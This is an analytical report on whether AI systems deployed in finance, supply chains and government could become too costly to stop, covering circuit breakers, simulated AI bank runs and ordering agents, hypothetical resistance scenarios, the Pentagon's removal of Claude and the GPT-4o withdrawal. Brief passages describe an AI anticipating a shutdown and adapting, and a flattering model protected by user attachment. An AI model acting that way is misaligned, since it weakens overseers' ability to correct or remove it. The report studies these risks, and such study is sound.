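*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices were generally lower and became much more volatile as they neared the threshold. The team then checked this against trading in E-minis from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market neared the threshold, volatility and trading rose and sharp falls became more likely. However, a market that has already lost 6% is usually receiving bad news, which would cause some of these effects even without a breaker.

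In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker with a threshold of 5%. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. Chen thinks the threshold was too low for a market that often moves a lot on ordinary news.

The US breaker tripped once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days that March, as the COVID-19 pandemic began. The March halts seem to have worked better. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that prices became more stable afterwards. The WFE represents the exchanges that operate such breakers, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic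 Them?* also concludes that the halts helped, because investors came back to buy the shares that had fallen furthest. Volatility still rose immediately after trading resumed.

The price record for those days is harder to interpret. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, but it also quotes the New York Stock Exchange as observing that on three of the four days the market settled near the 7% level for most of the day. On the other day, it later fell almost twice as far. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts, and suggests that they might not have been needed.

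*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the evidence as mixed on whether traders rush to sell when they expect a halt. Market-wide halts are rare, and many earlier studies used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the last minutes before a halt. The design of a breaker probably matters more than whether a market has one. A magnet effect would still be important for oversight, because the rule would change traders' behaviour before there was any order to disobey.

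### Run or stay

The programs of 2010 reacted to prices and volumes. More capable AI might also predict what other traders and the authorities are about to do. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to model how such predictions could affect a financial crisis.

When a shock arrives, a bank must decide whether to run, by selling assets and withdrawing its lending to others, or stay, by keeping its assets or buying what others are selling. The best choice depends on what everyone else does. If the shock passes, a bank that ran has sold cheaply for no reason. If everyone runs, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt.

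A bank may do better by running even when a wider run is unlikely. Suppose its assets are worth 100 if it and most other banks stay, and 95 if it runs alone. If most banks run, its assets are worth 80 if it runs too and 40 if it stays. Let p be the chance that most banks run. Staying is worth 100 − 60p on average, and running is worth 95 − 15p. Running is better once p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, even though all the banks would do best if they all stayed.

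Shared data and models make banks more likely to reach the same answer. Suppose ten banks use separate models, and their estimates of p range from 4% to 16%. Some sell and others buy, which absorbs part of the shock. If all ten use one model that estimates p at 12%, they all run, and the event happens despite its low estimated probability. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that the cost of building advanced AI will leave most institutions dependent on a few suppliers. AI systems can also learn by observing one another's decisions.

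Speed adds to the problem because every AI that decides to run tries to be first. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than the days or weeks they once took. They also expect AI to absorb small shocks quickly, so markets could look calmer than before until a large shock arrived. Each AI in this account already does what its bank wants, so making it serve the bank more faithfully would not prevent the run and might help the bank get out sooner.

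In the example, suppose a central bank promises in advance to lend enough that a bank that stays keeps 90 even if most others run. Staying is then better whether most others stay (100 against 95) or run (90 against 80). No bank has a reason to run, so the central bank may never have to lend. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore recommend lending facilities that start automatically when markets cross set thresholds, because a crisis might be over before a committee finishes meeting.

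Central banks have usually preferred to decide case by case without saying exactly when they will step in. This policy, called constructive ambiguity, discourages banks from taking extra risks on the assumption that they will be rescued. The disagreement over it is partly about how quickly a crisis would unfold. Ambiguity does little harm in a crisis that takes a week, but in one that takes an hour, banks that doubt the central bank will act in time have a reason to run at the start. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit the extra risk-taking by agreeing in advance on what banks must pledge as security.

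Danielsson and Uthemann's theory has not been tested in an AI-driven crisis. Their model treats the AI as a skilled maximiser, which is in tension with their claim that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, because crises are rare and each differs from the last. An AI that judged crises badly might run when it should stay, or the reverse. If many banks shared suppliers, they would make the same mistake together, but it could be either one.

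### Pausing a market or switching off its AI

Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that traditional circuit breakers suspend trading, but that financial institutions that depend on AI can't simply turn it off. A shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevented, and no single switch would cover AIs that interact across many institutions. AI might also anticipate an attempt to shut it down and adapt. It could do this without disobeying, for example by selling early because it expected a halt, which would produce a magnet effect.

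Defenders of circuit breakers have a good argument that, at least in trading, an authority doesn't need to switch off the AIs, because a breaker stops transactions and leaves the programs running. During the five-second pause in 2010, traders' programs could still send and cancel orders, and the auction that restarted the market relied on those orders. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, says that the March 2020 halts contributed to stability, though it calls for better coordination between markets before the stock exchanges open.

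Trading halts work because most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share. Other financial transactions are harder to delay. If a company's wages are due at noon, a halt doesn't postpone the deadline. For AI that manages payments and short-term borrowing, pausing the transactions could do much the same damage as switching off the AI.

### A shortage spread by obedience

The following scenario is a hypothetical case of the strict form of system-level resistance, so people and firms comply too.

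| Step | What happens | Observed before or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI agents move companies' spare cash to whichever bank or fund pays most, and banks' agents borrow by the hour. Because money arrives just in time, everyone keeps smaller reserves. | Assumed at this scale |
| 2 | Bad news about one bank arrives. Agents that rely on similar data withdraw money from it and from banks like it within minutes. | Bank runs are old, and buyers vanished within minutes in 2010. A run led by AI agents is assumed. |
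| 3 | The authorities order every agent to stop moving money until the next morning. All of them obey. | Exchanges have often halted trading. A halt covering company cash and bank funding is assumed. |
| 4 | Bills still fall due. Companies that can't reach their cash miss payments, and the firms waiting for those payments miss their own. | Assumed. In 2015, halts in some securities disrupted the pricing of others. |
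| 5 | The halt ends. The agents expect another one, so they withdraw more cash to keep within reach. | The evidence for a magnet effect in share markets is mixed. Its appearance here is assumed. |
| 6 | The run resumes. The authorities must either let it continue or order a second halt and cause more missed payments. | Assumed |

The fourth step depends heavily on the size of the reserves. Suppose ten companies stand in a line, and each owes 10 to the next. The first has 10 in a fund that its agent can no longer reach, and each of the others is waiting for the company before it to pay. If every company also holds 5 in reserve, the first pays 5, the second adds its own 5 and pays in full, and the missed payments total 5. If every company holds only 1, the first pays 1, the second pays 2, the third pays 3, and only the tenth pays in full. The missed payments then total 45, so agents that cut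 reserves from 5 to 1 to manage cash more efficiently would make a halt nine times as damaging.

Several ordinary measures could stop this sequence of events. The authorities could let agents pay bills but forbid them to move savings between banks. This would be a better order than the one in step 3, and the scenario counts as resistance only if no such order would work. The order might fail if agents could withdraw money by paying bills months early, which a hurried rule might not forbid. Companies could also keep staff who know how to make urgent payments by hand.

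Emergency lending is the strongest objection to the scenario. In the line of companies with reserves of 1, a loan of 9 to the first company would let all ten pay in full. A central bank can create the money, but it normally lends to banks, and it would have to get the loan to the right company before the bills fell due. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that automatic facilities might also have to cover large institutions that are not banks. Even then, the money would not reach an ordinary company unless its bank was willing and able to pass it on that afternoon.

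## Could automated supply chains become too costly to stop?

If an authority switches off the AI agents that place a supply chain's orders, any resulting shortage lasts until someone orders, makes and ships the missing goods. A central bank can lend newly created money within an afternoon, but medicine and spare parts take longer to produce. How much harm the shutdown does therefore depends on whether people can take over the ordering before stocks run out.

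### How the slack disappears

Automation saves money partly by removing things a firm would need if the automation stopped. For example, a warehouse might sell 100 boxes of a drug a day and wait three days for each delivery. If staff count the stock once a week, they need to order enough to cover ten days, or 1,000 boxes, because the next order is a week away and takes three days to arrive. If software counts continuously, 300 boxes and a small margin are enough. But if the software then stops and staff go back to weekly counts, the boxes run out after about three days, and the next delivery might not arrive until the tenth.

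Other losses make it slower to go back. Experienced buyers leave and suppliers stop taking orders from people, as at the hospital group that let an agent order blood. Dispatchers who planned delivery routes by hand get out of practice, and a company that switches to rented cloud computing sells its own servers.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a supply chain whose import port closes for three days. The closure raised the costs of a lean chain by 19.4%, from 594 to 709. A second chain, which followed a rule based on how people order, held much more stock, and its costs rose by only 2.5%. But the second chain cost 1,336 even when the port stayed open, so the lean chain was cheaper with or without a closure. Most of the second chain's cost came from erratic ordering, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of spare stock,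 but it still shows why a firm might accept a fragile supply chain.

Banks provide some of the best figures on how hard it is to reverse outsourcing. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reports in *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) that 82% of the critical functions these banks had outsourced to outside companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of these, 95% were also difficult or impossible for the bank to take back. So for roughly 78% of critical outsourced functions, a bank could not easily switch suppliers or resume the work itself. The figures cover all kinds of outsourcing, not just AI, and "difficult" could mean anything from a month of hard work to two years of it.

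### The bullwhip effect

A supply chain can also be unstable while everything is running. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in what customers buy grow into large changes in orders further up the chain.

Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each sell 100 crates a week and aim to keep twice the previous week's sales in stock. One week the shop sells 110. It orders 110 to replace them and 20 more to raise its stock from 200 to 220, so the wholesaler receives an order for 130. The wholesaler replaces those and adds 60 to its own stock, so it orders 190. The factory follows the same rule and makes 370. A 10% rise in sales has led to a 270% rise in production. The next week customers buy 110 again. The shop orders 110, the wholesaler orders only 70, and the factory makes nothing.

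Delays make the swings worse. Joo and colleagues describe experiments in which people kept over-ordering even when they knew the pattern of demand, partly because they did not fully count goods they had ordered but not yet received.

Most of these experiments use the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. They pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

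Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to AI agents. In the best setup, costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams playing under the same conditions. But the same agents' costs could vary widely between identical runs. Over 30 runs, agents using GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, with a worst run of 8,644. Agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B averaged 1,585, with a worst run of 2,847. Orders varied more from run to run at the distributor and factory than at the retailer, even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. Having the model answer 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't remove it.

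Training lowered costs, but only when it used the costs of the whole chain. Qwen's average cost then fell to 952 and its worst to 1,353. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This matters for the dispute over aligned AI, because independent firms would normally train their agents on their own costs. But the agents in the game couldn't talk to one another, and Kosoy argued that capable AIs would negotiate.

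A simple spending limit cut the untrained Qwen agents' average cost by 22% and their worst cost by 45%.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested compliance and stability together in a similar game with three small, recent models. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand for retailers and 13 to 179 times for suppliers. Yet with each model, the agents tried to break the rules in at most 7 of 288 decisions, mostly by ordering more than they could pay for, and Amar detected no proposals for illicit side payments. The swings came largely from agents ordering nothing for a while and then a lot at once.

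A standard ordering formula also amplified demand, about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier, so AI wasn't essential to the problem. Customers still received at least 94% of what they ordered in every game. Amar also found that repeating a game with the same customer demand could change the result by a factor of up to 17, so comparisons between the models are unreliable.

### A warning can start a rush

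Joo and colleagues used larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, to test how agents react to news of a possible stoppage. Six days before the port might close, every company received a warning of a 50% chance that it would. An update four days later raised or lowered that estimate.

When the update pointed towards a closure, three of the four AI-run chains ordered 1.8 to 3.3 times as much extra stock as a benchmark that covered the expected loss. The retailer and wholesaler in these chains also stocked up, although neither bought directly through the port. In the benchmark simulations, this kind of buying drained the importer's stock before the closure began. The warning raised average costs in all four AI-run chains, by about 3% to 16%, though the two smaller increases could be due to chance. A simple formula, under which only the importer bought extra stock to cover half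 the expected loss, did slightly better with the warning than without it.

Joo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cui and colleagues on a simulated drug supply chain, in which early alerts about shortages more than doubled stockpiling by AI buyers while total supply hardly changed. A regulator who gives firms advance notice of a shutdown might therefore cause part of the shortage the notice was meant to prevent.

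### What two outages cost

Accidents have stopped large parts of the software that firms rely on, though nobody has deliberately switched off a national supply chain as a test.

*Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that the company sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that crashed Windows computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. A checking program with a bug had approved the update. Customers could choose to run an older version of the main software as a precaution, but that choice didn't cover this kind of update, which went to everyone at once.

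The CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts that at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that other people depend on. *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (Axios, 2024) reports an insurer's estimate that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest American companies, including every airline among them, and cost them $5.4 billion. Delta's chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*.

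Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 also outlasted its cause. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and one of its database services relies on software to keep a list of network addresses up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how one program, running late, replaced the current list with an old one. A second program then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the service in Northern Virginia with no address. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers fixed it by hand a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

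By then, many of Amazon's servers had lost contact with the program that manages them. So many had to re-register that their registrations expired before the program could complete them and went back in the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually slowed new requests and restarted the managing computers, but delays then spread to other services. The whole event lasted about 14.5 hours.

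Actuarial Review reports an estimate that the outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and caused insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* puts the total losses of American companies at $500 million to $650 million.

A deliberate stop could cost less than these outages, because the authority could choose the timing and let firms prepare. It could also cost more, because a regulator that withdraws a flawed system wouldn't want to end the disruption as both companies did, by restoring the service customers already used. Encouragingly, Amazon responded to its outage by switching off the faulty address software worldwide until it could fix the flaw, while keeping the database service running.

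### When data centres all left the grid

In July 2024, many data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the electricity grid at almost the same moment. Each was following its own protective settings, and none had received an order. The *Incident Review* by NERC, the regulator responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, explains how this happened.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, equipment failed on a high-voltage line. The line's automatic controls tried three times at each end to reconnect it, which caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Data centres switch to batteries or generators when voltage drops, to protect their equipment. Many were also set to stay on backup power after three drops within a minute, until a person reconnected them.

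Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. About 1,260 megawatts of this disappeared at the third drop and did not return for hours. The sudden surplus of power slightly raised the grid's frequency, which took about four minutes to settle. The event did no serious harm, but the grid's operators had not anticipated it. Power Magazine points out that the counting devices did not account for utilities' standard practice of trying to reconnect a failed line.

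These were simple electrical controls, not AI agents, and they caused trouble by stopping too readily. Still, the event shows that removing many machines at once can itself be disruptive. NERC warned that bringing them all back at once could also cause problems, so a regulator halting AI across an industry might do better to halt and restart it in stages.

The problem recurred on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data centres left the same region's grid after a single line failed. Voltage rose when the first group left, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM, the grid operator, rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes. It said the data centres should have stayed connected, but NERC's reliability standards did not apply to them. Although NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says the regulator "must act now", PJM does not expect binding rules on staying connected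 through brief voltage changes until 2027, about three years after the first event. The case shows how long a known fault can last when the people who see it don't own the machines. It isn't resistance as defined here, because nobody with the authority to order the centres to change their settings had done so.

### Many firms, few models

Withdrawing an AI model is harder if most of an industry uses it. Suppose three models each handle a third of an industry's purchasing. If a regulator withdraws one, each of the other two has to take on 50% more work. With ten equal models, each of the remaining nine would have to take on only 11% more.

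Other technology markets are already concentrated. Thirty outside companies receive half of what large euro-area banks spend on outsourcing, according to the ECB, and Actuarial Review reports that Amazon and Microsoft control roughly half of cloud computing. Subcontracting can hide how concentrated a market is. The ECB found that banks' outsourcing contracts involve four subcontractors on average. Similarly, two procurement services from different companies could depend on the same AI model without their customers realising.

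When firms share a model, one order to withdraw it can affect all of them on the same day, even though Amar's repeated games show that sharing a model doesn't make every firm behave identically. A copy in another data centre would help during an outage but not after a withdrawal, because the order would cover the copy too.

### Why a stop might be affordable

There is plenty of evidence that firms cope with outages. Nearly all of CrowdStrike's customers were back online within ten days, and Amazon's within about a day. During the Amazon outage, customers who had paid to keep copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. The outage also led software engineers to discuss spreading systems across regions or leaving the public cloud altogether (InfoQ, 2025).

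Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and two thirds of them caused customers little or no disruption (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Almost a third of the incidents started with an outside company. The cyber analytics firm CyberCube said insurers had already modelled and priced for events like the Amazon outage (Carrier Management, 2025).

If firms can switch suppliers easily, withdrawing a flawed model may cost them very little. In this case the regulator wants firms to switch, as long as the substitute doesn't have the same flaw.

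This evidence is strong for short stoppages but weaker for a stop that lasts months, which insurers and firms have had less chance to observe. Firms can buy backup systems, but they might buy too few. Suppose a backup purchasing system costs a firm $2 million a year, and a long stop, expected once in 30 years, would cost the firm $30 million without one. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the firm sensibly goes without the backup. If a thousand firms make the same choice, a regulator considering a long stop faces $30 billion in losses to those firms. The firms' calculations also leave out the harm to patients who would go without medicine.

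### A withdrawal that has to be reversed

The scenario below is a hypothetical case of the strict form of system-level resistance. A country's medicine wholesalers use an AI model to choose suppliers and place orders. The model has a flaw that makes it accept forged safety certificates, so some unsafe batches reach patients.

| Step | What happens | Observed before or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most wholesalers come to use the same model. They hold ten days of stock and keep few human buyers. | Firms often rely on a few technology suppliers. One model dominating medicine purchasing is assumed. |
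| 2 | The regulator discovers the flaw and orders every wholesaler to stop using the model within a week. | Companies have withdrawn faulty software. An order on this scale is assumed. |
| 3 | Pharmacies and hospitals hear the news and order extra. | AI agents did this in simulations. The amount here is assumed. |
| 4 | Every wholesaler switches the model off on time. Staff and other software can place only 60% of the usual orders. | Banks find most critical suppliers hard to replace. The 60% is assumed. |
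| 5 | Stocks run out before the wholesalers can rebuild their purchasing, and patients miss treatment. | Assumed. The outages of 2024 and 2025 were much shorter. |
| 6 | The regulator suspends its order. The wholesalers restart the model, and unsafe batches reach patients again. | Assumed |

If wholesalers place only 60% of their usual orders, their stock shrinks by 0.4 days' supply each day, so ten days of stock lasts 25 days. If anxious customers also order 40% more than usual, it lasts only 12 or 13. Training new buyers might take 60 days, so the shortage would begin well before they were ready. With 30 days of stock and no rush to buy, the supply would have lasted 75 days, long enough to train new buyers without reversing the order to stop the automated system.

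The regulator might also have found a better instruction, such as letting the model keep placing orders but requiring people to check every certificate. The scenario counts as resistance only if this would fail, perhaps because there were too many certificates or the checkers couldn't recognise the forgeries. Limits on how much each customer could buy would slow the rush, much as spending limits helped in the experiments by Long and colleagues.

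Another option is to withdraw the model from a quarter of the wholesalers at a time. Total orders would fall by only 10%, and ten days of stock, if the wholesalers shared it, would last 100 days, long enough for the first group to train its buyers. But if each group needed 60 days, the last group would keep using the flawed model for about six months, and longer if stocks had to recover between groups. Whether that is too long depends on how dangerous the unsafe batches are compared with a shortage.

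### Rules that require a way out

Some regulators already require firms to prepare for losing a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to be able to leave technology contracts without disrupting their business or harming service to customers, and to write and test exit plans. According to A-Team Insight, the law also calls for stressed exit plans, which cover the sudden failure of a critical supplier. DORA applies only to finance, so it wouldn't have helped the medicine wholesalers.

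EU supervisors have published a list of critical technology providers that they oversee more closely. PwC Legal (2026) advises firms that depend heavily on a few of these providers to expect questions about how they would leave or replace them.

It is less clear how well such duties work. Before DORA applied, the ECB (2024) found that 12% of banks' critical outsourcing contracts did not comply with existing European rules, and that banks had not audited about three fifths of those contracts in the previous three years. Late in DORA's first year, the ECB (2025) was still telling banks to do more to fix weaknesses in their arrangements with outside suppliers. The yearly reports that DORA requires cover incidents, their effects and their costs, so they show how firms recover from outages but not whether a bank could leave a supplier for good.

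Even a well-tested exit plan covers only one firm. Suppose ten banks use the same AI model, and each plans to move to the same rival, which has room for two new customers. Each bank could test its plan alone and pass. If a regulator withdrew the model, eight of the ten would be unable to switch. A stop drill, in which people halt a system on purpose to see what breaks, would expose the problem only if at least three of the banks took part at once.

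## Why is an obedient AI hard to remove from an institution?

In 2026 the US Defense Department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, by a set deadline. Many of them relied on it. Claude did nothing to prevent its removal, but the process still took about seven months, roughly a fifth longer than planned.

### The order to remove Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

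On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Most had to stop at once, but the Defense Department got six months because Claude was already embedded in military platforms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the same day and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer set a 180-day limit, which ran out on 1 September.

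Civilian agencies moved much faster. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Office of Personnel Management announced an immediate block on Claude, and Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The model was equally passive everywhere, but institutions differed in how much people had built around it and how many security checks a replacement had to pass.

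In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, says swapping one model for another is simple. Reconnecting everything people have built around the model takes far longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Users also have to unlearn habits. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which of its answers to double-check, and may keep looking for the same mistakes in a new model that makes different ones.

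In one respect, Claude was easier to remove than an agent would be. Kahn describes the military's version as more like a chatbot than an agent, sitting on top of other software and unable to launch anything itself. Removing an agent that paid suppliers or scheduled repairs would leave more work undone.

### Slow-rolling

Air Force Times carried a Reuters report that March on how staff were responding to the order. Some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". They did by hand in Excel what Claude had done for them. The Marine Corps complied quickly. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a colonel who said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence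 analysis and targeting.

Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because some of its workflows were made with Anthropic's coding tool.

The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly for a different reason, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. That can be sensible for a single office. Suppose moving to another model costs $1 million now, or $1.2 million in a last-minute rush. If there is a 40% chance that the government lifts the ban first, waiting costs $720,000 on average. Waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of a reversal is above one in six. But if every office waits, the department reaches its deadline with most of the work undone, and a reversal looks more attractive.

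The government gave offices some reason to make that bet. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the department's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close". As late as September, the administration did not entirely agree about the company, as Curi (2026) described in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

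The deadline passed before the move was finished. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of it was done and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, which had looked like the hardest part, had moved months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that use of Claude had ended, more than a month after the deadline.

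Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better. That is the department's own account, and a migration percentage is weak evidence about lost productivity. Another official at the same conference told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Much of that difference came from the limits of the government's platform, where the official could not build agents.

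### What the department, the company and the courts said

The department held that the military must be free to use its software for every lawful purpose, and that no supplier should have a veto over operations. Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company had become hostile during the negotiations.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It offered to help the department switch to another supplier. It said that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. It regarded the supply-chain label as retaliation for its views.

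The courts disagreed, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and had given it no proper hearing beforehand. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the designation was reasonable because overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

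On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reports in a later article that 17 former officials supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, but the court had not decided by 20 November.

### Was this resistance?

An intervention has to come from someone with legitimate authority. The two courts disagreed about how much authority Hegseth had to penalize Anthropic and its other customers, but the department's right to remove Claude from its own systems was never in doubt, because Lin accepted that it could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

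Some people delayed, which suggests the weak form of system-level resistance, in which people obstruct although every AI complies. The lawsuits are weaker evidence of obstruction, because they were a lawful way to contest the order and didn't stop the removal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The department got what it had ordered, a little late and with downsides it was willing to accept. So the episode is at most a mild example of the weak form, and better evidence that a determined institution can remove an AI it relies on.

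Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. If those reports are right, the government was adding one of the company's products while removing another. But an exception that officials choose to make is a change of policy and doesn't show that they had lost control.

The six-month allowance is more worrying than the late finish. The department called Anthropic an unacceptable risk to national security, yet kept using Claude, including, according to Reuters, in operations during the conflict with Iran, a contradiction that Anthropic's lawyers pointed out. The allowance is a rough measure of dependence, since it suggests the department thought stopping immediately would do more harm than several more months of use. That delay may have been tolerable in a dispute over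 contract terms, but it would have been much harder to accept if Claude had been feeding false intelligence to commanders.

The department also had alternatives. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, and xAI's Grok was available. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it. EU law requires banks to have exit plans, which are meant to reveal this kind of reliance before a bank has to leave a supplier in a hurry.

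### The chatbot that users wanted back

OpenAI had trouble withdrawing one of its own models, even though it owned the model and ran the service. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because their work relied on GPT-4o and others because they felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. Altman later wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

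OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on its second attempt, on 13 February 2026. It had given two weeks' notice in January, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and some users protested again. Waiting had made the withdrawal easier, because most people had moved to newer models. At the hospital group that let an agent order its blood supplies, waiting made the agent harder to remove, because the alternatives disappeared.

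Some critics argue that GPT-4o's manner helped create the attachment that protected it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, and explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on approval favours answers that please people. People who enjoy those answers grow attached to the model and object when its owner takes it away, so the model can be protected without wanting to survive.

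The argument is plausible, but the protests alone can't establish it. OpenAI had withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o months earlier. On GPT-5's first day, the software that chose between its faster and slower modes failed, which made the model seem less capable. Some of the people asking for GPT-4o may have just wanted a product that worked. OpenAI was also reversing its own decision, not an outside authority's order. If a regulator had ordered the withdrawal on safety grounds, the same protests would have put pressure on politicians to back down.

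### Robodebt

Welfare agencies have a longer record with automated decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used ordinary data-matching software, not AI, to claim that people on benefits had been overpaid.

The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half with no earnings. The software spread the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The agency then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

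Government lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that such debts had no proper legal basis. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone eight weeks later, almost five years after its lawyers' warning.

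Only the ministers responsible or the heads of the two departments involved could have stopped the scheme on their own, and they could have done so at any time. The tribunal could cancel only the debts that came before it, and Carney made five such rulings while the software could send thousands of notices a week. The Ombudsman could only investigate and make recommendations. The Federal Court could rule on the method, but only if somebody sued, and the government wiped one early claimant's debt before a judge could decide the case.

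Officials also broke rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the proposal put to Cabinet was misleading and that officials deliberately misled the Ombudsman. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission concluded that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. So Robodebt can't be an example of the strict form, in which people comply too. It hardly fits the weak form either, because nobody with the power to end the scheme ordered it to end until November 2019, and the averaging stopped when the government gave that order.

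### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid parents' childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether they had qualified. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. For example, a parent who received €10,000 and should have paid €1,000 of the childcare bill, but could prove paying only €900, might have to repay the full €10,000. Thousands of families fell into debt, many of them after officials had wrongly treated them as fraudsters.

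A self-learning model helped choose whom to check by giving applications a risk score, and for a time it counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who reviewed high-scoring applications could not see why the model had picked them. This left the reviewers with little basis for challenging the model.

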